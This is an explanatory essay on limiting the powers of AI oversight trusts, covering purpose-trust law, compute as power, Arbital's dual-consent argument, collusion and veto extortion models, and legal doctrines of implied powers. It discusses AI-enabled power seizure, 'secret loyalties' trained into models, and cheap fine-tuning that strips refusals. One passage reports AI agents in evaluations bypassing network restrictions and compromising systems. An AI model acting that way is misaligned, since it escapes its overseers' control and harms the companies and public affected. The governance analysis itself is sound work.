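# Limits on the powers of an AI oversight trust

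## What an oversight trust is and which powers are in question

An oversight trust is a body that holds powers over a developer of advanced AI, or over an AI system, for a stated purpose and not for its own benefit. The purpose might be to keep the developer's systems safe, or to ensure that both the public and the shareholders benefit from them. Some of these bodies are legal trusts, while others only resemble trusts, such as a board with a charter and an endowment, or an agency that several states create by treaty.

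The designers of an oversight trust have to decide what it may do. One answer is a rule of restraint, which gives each part of the trust only the powers its function requires. Under this rule, the trust has no computing hardware of its own, no means of forcing anyone to obey, and no general authority to act in the outside world. The rule rests on some trust law and on a few distinctions between kinds of power.

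### Trusts and purpose trusts

In an ordinary trust, a founder (lawyers say "settlor") hands property to trustees, who legally own it but must manage it for someone else, the beneficiary. For example, a grandmother might put money in trust for a grandchild's schooling. The bank that serves as trustee holds the account and signs the cheques, but it can't treat the money as its own.

A written document, or charter, sets the trust's terms. The Delaware Code calls this document the "governing instrument" and defines it as a will, trust agreement or other instrument that creates or defines a fiduciary's duties and powers. A fiduciary is a person who must use those powers for someone else's benefit or for a particular purpose.

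The grandchild can also complain to a court if the bank misbehaves. The law traditionally required human beneficiaries for this reason. A guide on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, explains that a valid trust needed somebody to enforce it. Charitable trusts were the exception, because the attorney general could enforce them on the public's behalf.

A purpose trust has no beneficiary of this kind. Its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes Anthropic's trust in this way. The three helped draft the arrangement as the company's outside counsel. The form suits AI oversight because the people it's meant to serve are often "humanity" or "the public", neither of which can appear in court.

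Many US states now allow purpose trusts by statute and have had to decide who enforces them. Delaware gives this role to a person called an enforcer. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, the charter can appoint an enforcer. If it appoints nobody, or if the last enforcer is no longer willing and able to serve, the state's Court of Chancery can appoint one. The trust's purpose can be almost anything "not impossible of attainment".

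The property in an oversight trust matters for the rights attached to it, such as a vote in the election of a company's directors or a contractual right to see test results, and may be worth very little as an investment. A limit on what an oversight trust may own is therefore largely a limit on what it may do.

### A trust with four organs

Suppose a founder sets up a trust over a single company, the developer, which trains large AI models. The charter gives the trust one purpose: the developer should release no model that poses a serious danger to the public. The trust has four organs, an organ being a part with its own function:

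- The council decides whether a release may go ahead.
- The inspectorate tests the developer's AI systems and reports what it finds.
- The review panel hears appeals against the council's decisions.
- The secretariat keeps the records.

In a typical case, the developer would finish a model and notify the secretariat, which opens a file. The inspectorate spends six weeks on tests, such as trying to get the model to break into a practice computer network, and sends its report to the council. The council reads the report and withholds consent until the developer fixes a fault. The developer thinks the inspectors botched a test and appeals to the review panel, whose members sit on no other organ. The panel reads the file, hears both sides, and either upholds the decision or sends the case back.

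To do this, the council needs the report and a vote that counts, the panel needs the file, and the secretariat needs storage and some clerks. The inspectorate is the difficult case because it needs access to the model and machines to run it on. But no organ in the story needs a private data centre, a squad of officers or a program running freely on the internet.

### From being told to acting alone

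The powers that a body like this might hold fall into seven kinds.

| Power | What the holder can do | Example in the four-organ trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive information | Learn what the developer is doing | The developer notifies the secretariat before it trains a new model |
| Advise | Give an opinion that the developer may ignore | The inspectorate recommends another month of tests |
| Appoint | Choose people who will decide | The council elects two of the developer's directors |
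| Block | Stop an act, without being able to carry out another in its place | The council withholds consent to a release |
| Command | Put the developer under a duty to do something | The council orders the developer to withdraw a model already on sale |
| Compel | Make the order take effect against the developer's will | The trust's officers enter the data centre and switch off the machines |
| Act for itself | Do the thing directly, by its own means | The trust runs the model on its own machines, for ends it has chosen |

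The table lists the powers roughly from weak to strong. A trust that appoints most of a company's directors may have more influence than one that can only block a release, because the directors can do everything the company can do.

Much of the case for a limited trust relies on the power to block. A council that blocks a release leaves things as they were. It can't build a model itself, though the developer can return with a different one. Blocking is therefore a fairly modest power when leaving things as they are is safe. It is less modest when the council could block an urgent repair to a system that millions of people already use, because it would then be choosing to leave the fault in place.

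An order from the council gives the developer a duty to obey, but the council cannot itself compel obedience. If the developer ignores the order, the trust can go to a court, and any force that follows comes from the court. Commanding and compelling are easy to confuse because in daily life an authority's order usually has force behind it.

### Compute, coercive force and external action

**Compute** means the computing hardware and running time used to train, run or test AI systems, such as a rack of AI chips that the inspectorate uses for a month of tests. It is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from inference, in which the finished model responds to inputs.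 One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but inferences are so numerous that, according to the paper, they already took up most AI compute in 2024.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at the second threshold would reach the first in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Because hardware is measured in operations per second and training runs in total operations, a cap on what a trust may use has to specify both machines and time.

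**Coercive force** is the ability to make others comply against their will, by physical or legal compulsion. Police who enter a data centre with a warrant and cut the power are using it. Some writers define it more broadly. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, separates soft power, which works through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion, from hard power, which works through coercion, and it counts economic threats as hard power along with violence. If that definition were extended slightly, a council that refuses consent to a profitable release would be coercing the developer, and there would be no difference between blocking and compelling. The narrower meaning keeps the two separate but excludes some real pressure.

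**External action** means any act by the trust towards parties other than the body it oversees, such as signing a contract, filing a lawsuit, making a public statement, or running software that does things on the internet. The secretariat takes an external action when it rents servers from a cloud company.

The power to sign contracts is also a way of getting compute. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, and a trust with a bank account and no limits on the contracts it could sign could do the same. A charter that forbade the trust to own chips but let it lease them would do very little to limit its access to compute.

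### Why compute is a source of power

Computers are listed alongside police powers, though they threaten nobody by themselves, because control over them affects who must agree before something large can happen.

Most large undertakings need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that even dictators depend on others, and argues that an automated army and police force, designed to follow orders with total loyalty, could end that dependence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally, similarly argues that a traditional coup takes numerous conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without them. It adds that human intermediaries usually leave a paper trail, so removing them also removes much of the evidence.

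Compute enters because it sets how many of these artificial workers there can be. Sastry and colleagues describe the compute that a deployed model needs as, in essence, a product of the model's design and size and the number of copies in use. Turn that round and the number of copies is

N = C / c,

where C is the number of operations per second that the hardware delivers and c is the number that one working copy uses. If a copy uses 10^14 operations a second (a made-up but not silly figure), a cluster that delivers 10^18 can run 10,000 copies. Double the cluster and there are 20,000, and no additional person has had to agree to anything.

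Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. But a finished model already contains most of that work, and it's a file that people can copy. An inspectorate may well hold a copy for testing. Hardware could then be the main thing the inspectorate lacks, so its compute needs more care than the secretariat's.

The AI systems might also refuse to go along. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. If models reliably behaved that way, some of the old check would survive automation. But the refusal comes from training, and anyone with the model file and enough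 compute may be able to remove it with further training. Sastry and colleagues note that such training typically takes much less compute than the original training, so it would be rash to assume that a model's refusal is as hard to remove as an army's.

These arguments are about what could happen, and they depend on how capable AI systems are. The scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* assumes systems that exceed top human experts at tasks such as political persuasion, military command and cyber operations. Both works are about a dictator or a cabal rather than overseers, so applying them to a trust is an inference, though a small one, because N = C / c holds whoever owns the machines. A trust with a dozen chips is no danger to anyone. How many chips would be too many depends on what the models available at the time can do with them, so a fixed ceiling in a charter would go out of date.

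Compute is easier to limit than data, algorithms and trained models, which are simple to copy and hard to keep from people. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that outsiders can detect large clusters, measure what they do and exclude users from them. An auditor would find it hard to tell whether a trust secretly holds a copy of a model, but much easier to tell whether it runs a data centre.

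### The principle and what it leaves open

Under the principle of functional necessity, each organ of an oversight trust has the powers its function requires and no others. The four-organ trust therefore has no independent compute, no coercive force and no general authority for external action. The inspectorate may use borrowed compute, which is provided for a set task and which the trust neither owns nor controls. The secretariat may hire an accountant. Neither permission extends to other activities.

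Trust law already has a similar rule for property. Delaware's statute says that trustees may apply the property of a purpose trust only to its intended use, but it doesn't limit how much they hold. The Arizona Legislature's *14-10409. Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* also limits the amount. If a court finds that the property is worth more than the intended use requires, the surplus goes back to the founder, if still living, unless the charter provides otherwise. Functional necessity applies the same principle to powers, so a trust can't justify keeping surplus powers by promising to use them well.

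The principle doesn't settle how much information or money the trust should have. The inspectorate might need the model file itself, or it might only need to send the model questions and read the answers. The trust has to pay salaries, and too small a budget would make it dependent on whoever tops it up, but it could use a large reserve to rent compute.

Blocking power is the hardest of these powers to define. A council that can block one release has a narrow veto, but one that can block every training run, hire and budget can demand nearly anything in exchange for its consent, and so effectively commands the developer. Saying that the function "requires" a veto leaves open which decisions the veto should cover.

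The principle could apply to a trust over one company, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which by Anthropic's account selects members of the company's board and advises its leadership. It could apply to a private, external board that rules on a company's decisions, as the Oversight Board does for Meta's social networks. It could also apply to an international agency like the one proposed in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which would inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

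## Why an overseer should not be able to act alone

The main argument for limiting an oversight trust concerns the motives of the people who run it. It goes roughly like this:

1. People who direct a powerful AI system face a temptation to misuse it.
2. Overseers face the same temptation.
3. An overseer who can use the system without anyone else's agreement is therefore a second possible abuser.
4. So an overseer should be able to stop acts but not to perform them.

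The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that a bad overseer does less damage with only a veto than with control of the machines. This is usually true, but it can fail when the action being vetoed is urgent.

### The Arbital entry on moral hazard

Most of this argument is in Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development*, a two-paragraph entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The entry uses "moral hazard" to mean that the directors of an advanced AGI give in to the temptation to use it in ways that everyone else would regard as bad, such as declaring themselves God-Emperors. Economists use the term differently, for the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences.

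The entry gives this temptation as one reason to eventually want an AGI that takes no human commands. It would instead follow something like "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The programmers would then spend less time exposed to the temptations of power. But such a system poses much harder safety problems, so the entry advises against building the first AGI that way. In the meantime people have to be in charge, and anyone who proposes oversight of them should "think hard about moral hazard in the overseers".

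The entry itself proposes a Task AGI, which carries out particular tasks that people set. Both the programmers and the overseers should have to agree on a task before the AGI carries it out, a requirement called dual consent. Without it, the temptation may pass to the overseers, who could be even less trustworthy than the programmers.

The agreement must also be necessary "in practice". The entry's example of a failure is a group of overseers who could redevelop the technology within a month, in a form that responded only to them. On paper these overseers would have only a veto, but they could do without the programmers within a month.

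### How the condition limits compute

The time that a trust needs to rebuild a system is, ignoring the engineers' working time,

T = W / R,

where W is the number of operations that the training takes and R is the number of operations per second that the trust's hardware delivers. Suppose that the developer's model took 10^26 operations to train and the trust has a cluster that delivers 10^18 a second. Training an equivalent from scratch would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. That looks safe.

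But an inspectorate that already holds a copy of the model needs only enough further training to change whom the model obeys. If that takes 1% of the original compute (an invented figure), the same cluster finishes in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, well under Arbital's month. If the model would already do what the trust wanted, the trust could switch it on without further training.

A trust that holds both the model and a private cluster can't satisfy the condition by promising to respect the developer's veto. The charter has to keep T long, and W is hard to control because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. The remaining variable to limit is R, the trust's hardware. The right limit depends partly on how much compute testing needs, but the Arbital entry already gives the reason for having one.

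### A worked example

Suppose the developer and the trust would each misuse the AI system with probability 5% over some period, given the chance. The figure is invented, and we assume for now that whether one party would misuse the system is independent of whether the other would.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer acts alone and there is no trust | 0.05 | 5% |
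| Either party can act alone | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 | 9.75% |
| The trust can act alone, but the developer needs the trust's consent | 0.05 | 5% |
| Each needs the other's consent | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |

Adding an overseer who can act alone nearly doubles the original 5% risk. If that overseer can also veto the developer, the risk returns to 5%, but all of it now comes from the overseer, which is the transfer that Arbital warns about. Dual consent cuts the original risk by a factor of twenty.

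That factor depends heavily on the two parties failing independently. If their failures have correlation r, the chance that both fail is 0.0025 + 0.0475r.

| Correlation | Misuse if both must agree | Misuse if either can act alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Under dual consent, even a correlation of 0.2 between the two parties' failures makes misuse nearly five times as likely as it would be with no correlation. At a correlation of 1, the two parties always go wrong together, so adding the second party does not change the risk.

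Correlation could come from hiring, because few people understand frontier AI and many of them have worked for the same few companies. It could also come from the tools. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate by Tully and colleagues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that failures in these services could hit many companies at once. The problem would be worse if an inspectorate used the developer's own model to summarise the developer's test results.

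### Collusion

Parties can also fail together when one recruits the other. Suppose a developer intent on misuse has probability c of winning over an otherwise honest trust through money, flattery or the promise of a job. The chance of misuse is then 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95c), which is 1.2% when c is 0.2 and 5% when c is 1.

If a corrupt trust can also recruit an honest developer, either party can instigate misuse, and the chance of it becomes 0.0025 + 0.095c, where c is the chance that a corrupt party recruits an honest one. Once c exceeds one half, this is above 5%, and dual consent is worse than leaving the developer in sole charge. The break-even point is one half whatever the original 5% was, so dual consent is only worth having between parties who are hard to recruit.

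Many people worry that AI companies will win over their regulators. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls regulatory capture a big risk of AI safety regulation. It uses the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, in which an industry seeking an advantage and a sincere public-interest group both press for more regulation, for different reasons. Under this theory, capture doesn't require bribery. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, maps both industry interference and government complicity.

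The most obvious way for a developer to gain influence over its overseer is to pay it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, give the example of the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor Arthur Andersen millions. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed. They propose that AI developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no developer pays its own supervisors. They also borrow a test of independence from NASA, which has safety-critical software checked by separate teams with their own managers and budget. An oversight trust with its own budget could still fail this test on expertise if everything it knew about the model came from the developer.

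Hostility between the two parties would reduce collusion too. *The Oversight Dilemma*, an online worked model of how to oversee an American president, puts the probability that an overseer is corrupt at 15% if it is loyal to the president and 3% if it is opposed. These figures are guesses with no data behind them, though it seems right that an opposed overseer is less likely to be corrupt. But a hostile overseer will also refuse more things it ought to allow.

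### The price of two consents

Suppose each party wrongly refuses 10% of good acts. If the two judge independently, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good acts go ahead, so dual consent blocks 19%, compared with 10% for one decision-maker. Dual consent blocks fewer good acts if both parties tend to refuse the same ones, but that correlation also weakens the protection against misuse.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how bad misuse is. Let H be the harm from misuse during the period, B the value of one good act, and n the number of good acts proposed. Compared with a developer in sole charge, dual consent prevents an expected harm of 0.0475H and loses an extra 0.09nB. It pays when

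H > 1.9nB (approximately).

With a hundred good acts, the misuse would have to be about 190 times as bad as losing one good act to justify dual consent. The seizure of a government could easily be that bad, but a misleading advertisement is unlikely to be. By these numbers, dual consent is worth requiring for a few dangerous acts but not for the developer's ordinary business.

### How good are the premises?

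Recent work supports the claim that AI creates opportunities for misuse better than it supports any estimate of how many people would take them. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how an AI company's chief executive might train "secret loyalties" into models and use them to seize control of government systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says that people in power can already restrict the public's freedom, and that AI could help them pursue more power. Neither source gives an estimate like the 5% in the example.

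*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone doesn't establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that one would also need to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. This weakens the argument against powerful developers and powerful overseers equally. Courts, journalists and disgruntled staff might still constrain a trust with its own data centre. The argument for limits is strongest if AI would let the trust act without those people's cooperation.

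A developer might also try to remove the temptation by building AI that refuses unlawful orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains that this isn't enough for governments, because the law always has gaps and clever AI systems will be good at finding them. It proposes applying advice and consent, the US Senate's role in appointments, to major government deployments of AI. The proposal comes from lawyers worried about the state, while Arbital's entry is about programmers, but both call for a second party's agreement.

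The claim that overseers face the same temptation is harder to dispute, since it only assumes that they are ordinary people. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it applies to their own proposal. They write that "There is no last checker, only the next one", and that a supervisor is one more agent whose interests may differ from the public's.

*The Oversight Dilemma* uses invented figures to estimate the expected cost of an unsupervised president at about $65 billion per term. An ombudsman who catches 80% of violations reduces this to $12.9 billion but adds $22.9 billion of risk from the ombudsman's own failings, for a total of $35.8 billion. The ombudsman in this model has no military force, but can read everything and delay, veto or publicise what the president does. The largest part of the ombudsman's own risk, $7.5 billion, comes from blocking legitimate acts for partisan reasons. If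 these figures are even roughly reasonable, removing an overseer's power to act reduces the danger from that overseer but leaves a good deal of it.

Dual consent also does not prevent harm that nobody chooses. Hadshar describes power concentrating gradually as AI replaces human labour, with people no longer able to withhold their work and governments depending less on their taxes. There may be no single decision for a trust to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a faster case, in which AI agents in OpenAI's training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, so a rule that two humans must agree to each step would not have applied. A trust could have refused consent to the evaluations, but only if it had foreseen the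 problem.

### A weak overseer may leave the developer dominant

Developers already have a great deal of power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how control over compute, cloud services, data and distribution lets a few companies shape the conditions in which everyone else uses AI. Keeping the overseer weak does not change that. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) presents regulation as a race between policymakers and a rising interest group. A trust that starts with few powers might lose such a race early.

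Some writers therefore want stronger overseers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends independent oversight bodies with the power to subpoena documents and testimony. It also recommends public AI infrastructure, so that states and citizens don't depend entirely on AI that companies control.

The best reply is that private compute would be a poor remedy for this weakness, because giving the trust a data centre takes nothing away from the developer. The trust also could not hope to match a developer's compute. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A trust with that much hardware would be another frontier developer in need of an overseer.

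Public AI capability can also go to institutions other than the overseer. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to the best models, and favours spreading compute more widely. She's wary of international bodies that would put all AI development in one institution, and prefers a governing body that contracts with several competing developers. These measures would check a dominant developer without letting the trust act alone.

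Part of the objection still holds, though. Arbital's condition applies to both parties, but the developer controls the machines, and if it can run or release a model despite the trust's refusal, the arrangement isn't dual consent in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that contracts are weakest when the stakes are highest, because a company that would lose years of work by stopping can withdraw, restructure or move. They also point out that the outside evaluators whom AI companies promised to admit in September 2026 can inspect and warn but can't stop anything. A trust that can't use force has to rely on courts and contracts to enforce its refusal. If those fail, the first row of the worked example applies and the risk is back at 5%.

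### Choosing better overseers

Suppose the founders find trustees who are much more honest than the average executive and would misuse power with probability 1%, while the developer's figure remains 5%. If either party can act alone, the risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95%, which is still higher than the 5% risk without a trust. If the trustees take sole control, the risk is 1%. If both must consent, the risk is 0.05% when the parties are independent, and it can't exceed 1% however correlated they are. (This assumes the 1% includes the chance that the developer corrupts the trustees.) The trustees' honesty is therefore a good reason to give them a veto, but not much of a reason to give them more power than that.

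The remaining objection is that dual consent blocks too many good acts for the misuse it prevents. With trustees this honest, it reduces misuse by less than one percentage point compared with leaving them in sole charge, and it blocks an extra 9% of good acts. Somebody who was sure of the 1% might reasonably prefer to let the trustees act alone. But nobody can measure that figure in advance. The founders also choose only the first trustees, and owning a large cluster makes a trust more attractive to people who shouldn't run it.

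### Vetoes used for extortion or delay

Giving an overseer only the power to block has a respectable precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the Roman tribunes, who could stop government actions but not run the government, though they later proposed laws as well. Yet an overseer with only a veto can still demand something in return for its approval.

If a release would earn a developer $10 million a day, a council that can withhold consent for sixty days can cost the developer $600 million. Even without any chips, a dishonest council could demand anything worth up to roughly that amount in return for its consent, such as a donation to a friendly institute or a job for a trustee's son.

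The best reply is to make the veto narrow and brief. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short published list of acts that a supervisor can stop:

- a training run above a stated amount of compute
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed test environment

An emergency stop would be short, only a separate body could extend it, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. If the stop lapsed after ten days, the dishonest council in the example could threaten a loss of $100 million instead of $600 million. To threaten more, it would have to persuade the separate body to extend the stop.

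*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar safeguards for a different problem, the military use of AI research. It would let universities veto particular uses of research, but not the research itself or its publication. In its sample charter, a veto requires five of eight votes within thirty days and must come with written reasons. An appeals board can reverse a veto, and the committee reviews each one every year. Requiring several votes makes extortion harder, because the extortioner needs accomplices. *The Oversight Dilemma* calculates that if each of five members independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority is only 0.86%. It also assumes that committees leak more and miss more than a single expert does.

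Sahoo and colleagues concede that hostile actors could capture a veto, but reply that the alternative is no constraint at all. That reply is inadequate for an oversight trust, because its founders can choose between a broad veto and a narrow one.

Delay is harder to prevent than extortion, because a slow council may be careful or short of staff. A charter could treat silence after thirty days as consent, but a developer could then submit more paperwork than the council could review in that time. If silence counted as refusal instead, the council could block a release by doing nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that later reviewers could at least see neglect.

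The objection still holds most clearly for urgent repairs to models already in public use, because these repairs cannot wait a week for an appeal. The charter could let the developer make them without consent and have the council review them afterwards. The developer would then have a reason to label other changes as repairs, so the charter would need to define repairs narrowly, for example as changes that only remove a capability or return the system to a version the council had already approved.

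## How to decide which powers a function requires

Founders who give each organ only the powers its function requires must decide whether "requires" means that the organ can't do its job without a power or only that it finds the power useful. An inspectorate that wants a data centre will prefer the second meaning.

### An exact definition

A set of powers is sufficient for a function if an organ with only those powers can perform the function to a stated standard. An organ satisfies functional necessity if its powers are sufficient and no weaker set would be. It can therefore break the rule by having too few powers or too many. An inspectorate with no access to the developer's model has too few, and one with a private data centre has too many.

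The definition of a function includes a standard because more testing nearly always finds a few more faults. No amount of compute is enough if the inspectorate's function is to find every fault. If its function is to run forty listed tests on each model and report the results, it needs only enough compute to run them.

The definition compares sets of powers because a single power is rarely indispensable. Suppose the inspectorate could test a model either on machines it owns or on machines that a university lends it. Neither power is indispensable, because the inspectorate could use the other. A drafter who considered the two powers one at a time might therefore strike out both and leave the inspectorate unable to test anything. The drafter should compare the two sufficient sets and choose the weaker one, which lets the inspectorate do less outside its function. Here that is borrowing, because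 the machines go back to the university after the test.

Some sets of powers are hard to rank by strength. A right to publish findings and a right to sue might each be enough to make a developer hand over documents. Publication can quickly ruin a company's reputation, while a lawsuit is slow and supervised by a judge but can end in a binding court order. The definition doesn't settle which right is weaker, so the founders have to use their judgement.

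### Four similar rules

Three of the rules that people might confuse with functional necessity appear together in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union.

Under conferral, the European Union may act only within the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties. Conferral concerns where a power comes from, not whether granting it was wise. If a charter expressly gave the inspectorate a private army, the inspectors would comply with conferral every time they used it. Drafters use functional necessity to decide which powers the charter should grant, and conferral then limits officeholders to those powers.

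The principle of proportionality bars the European Union from going further than its objectives require. Courts often add that a measure's harm must not outweigh its benefit. Suppose the inspectorate could detect secret training runs only by reading every employee's private messages. That power would be necessary for the function, but the founders might reasonably decide that the intrusion is too great and give up the function. A test of functional necessity can't be used to weigh harm against benefit in this way, because it assumes that the function will be carried out.

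Subsidiarity is about who should have the function in the first place. The Union should act only where its member states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves. If a national safety institute already tests every model to the same standard, subsidiarity suggests that the trust needs no inspectorate. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses "functionally necessary" in this sense, to ask whether a higher authority acts only at the level where it has to. He requires evidence that lower levels have failed, a scope in proportion to that failure, and a way to keep that scope from expanding.

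Rost also describes how weak the rule can be in practice. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object to a proposed EU law, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of support among governments, but did not accept the parliaments' argument. Rost adds that a very capable authority would face constant pressure to take on more, because it could do almost any job better than the level below. He has a superintelligent AI in mind, but an inspectorate with much better tools than the national regulators would face some of the same pressure.

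The closest parallel is least privilege, a computer security principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. A program that prints documents needs to read them and send them to the printer, but it doesn't need to delete files. If its privileges are limited this way, an attacker who takes it over can do little beyond printing. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so applying the principle to trustees doesn't imply that they are suspected of wrongdoing.

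Limiting an institution's powers differs from limiting a computer program's in two ways. A computer blocks a forbidden operation automatically, whereas someone has to notice when an inspectorate exceeds its charter. Also, nobody can completely specify the work of a council that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, as a programmer can for a print job.

### How widely judges have read "necessary"

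The US Constitution lets Congress make laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers. The list doesn't mention banks, but Congress created the Second Bank of the United States in 1816. According to Teaching American History's *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the state of Maryland taxed the bank's notes in 1818 and sued its cashier, James McCulloch, for $110 when he refused to pay.

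Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in 1819, held that Congress could choose any means that suited a legitimate end, provided that the Constitution didn't prohibit it. Maryland's lawyers had argued that "necessary" covered only means without which Congress couldn't use a listed power at all. Marshall replied that people often call something necessary when they mean that it's convenient or useful. Another clause of the Constitution has the phrase "absolutely necessary", which suggested to him that "necessary" alone meant something weaker. He also declined to have judges measure how necessary a means was.

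On this reading, the inspectorate may own its data centre. Owning machines is convenient and plainly suits the purpose of testing, and it is allowed unless the drafters of the charter thought to prohibit it.

Marshall read the word widely because people who write a constitution to last for generations can't foresee every crisis, and a narrow reading could leave their successors helpless. The founders of an AI oversight trust can foresee even less. But James Madison, who had helped write the Constitution, complained that the ruling gave Congress a discretion with no "practical limit" (quoted in Teaching American History). President Andrew Jackson still called the bank unconstitutional when he vetoed its renewal in 1832. According to Teaching American History, the wide reading had become generally accepted by the twentieth century.

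International judges have tended to ask for a closer connection between the function and the power. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine. The UN General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury, for its own loss and for the victim's. The UN Charter doesn't mention claims for victims, but the majority in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) found that the UN had the power to make them "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". This is an implied power, which judges read into a charter because they think the body's functions need it.

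The majority reasoned that the UN has to send people to dangerous places. A victim's own government might have no legal ground for a claim, or might not want to make one. An agent who had to rely on their own government for protection might also become less independent of it.

Judge Hackworth accepted only half of this (*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, 1949). He agreed that the UN could claim for its own loss, because member states had given it power to make contracts, own property and go to court, and it could hardly use those powers without defending its interests. But he thought that implied powers had to serve express ones, and he saw no need for the UN to claim on behalf of victims, since their governments could still do so in the usual way. The UN's own claim could include whatever it had properly paid to the victim or the family. If states wanted the UN to do more, they could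 agree to let it.

Both sides accepted that an implied power had to be necessary, but they disagreed largely about whether somebody else could do the job. Hackworth thought the victim's government could. The majority thought that relying on that government's help would compromise the agent. An inspectorate that depends on the developer for its machines is in a similar position.

The same court refused the World Health Organization (WHO) an implied power in 1996. The WHO had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the last is to take "all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization". That objective is the highest possible level of health for everybody in the world, so a generous reading of the last function could cover almost anything.

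In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice declined to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal. The judges accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of a nuclear attack. But those effects, and the measures needed to treat them, would be the same whether or not the attack was legal, so the WHO could do its job without knowing the law on nuclear weapons. The WHO's member states had argued that prevention was the only proper treatment for nuclear war. The judges replied that the WHO could undertake only the kinds of prevention that fell within its functions, and that other parts of the UN were responsible for arms and the use of force. The court answered a similar question from the General Assembly on the same day.

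The states that took part had disagreed sharply about what such organisations are for. According to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, some held that the WHO existed only for its express tasks, together with any implied powers "absolutely necessary" to them. The judges didn't go that far. They quoted their 1949 formula with approval but reached the opposite result from the 1949 case, because they found no link between the power and the WHO's work. This suggests asking, for an oversight trust, whether an organ would do its task any differently if it had the power. The UN would, since it could promise its agents protection, but the WHO would treat the same burns in the same way with or without the power.

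### Meroni, ESMA and the amount of discretion

A power can pass that check and still leave its holder too much choice. European Union law has a doctrine about this, which began with a dispute over scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, let two private bodies run a scheme to even out scrap prices. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the High Authority had delegated too much power.

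*Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) traces more than sixty years of rules on delegation to a passage that lawyers still cite, which distinguishes two kinds of power. An institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" whose use a court can strictly review against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace the institution's. In the words that Patrin quotes, delegating a wide discretion "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility". For example, a clerk who collects two euros on every tonne of scrap is executing a policy, while a clerk who sets the rate at whatever will keep the steel industry healthy is making one.

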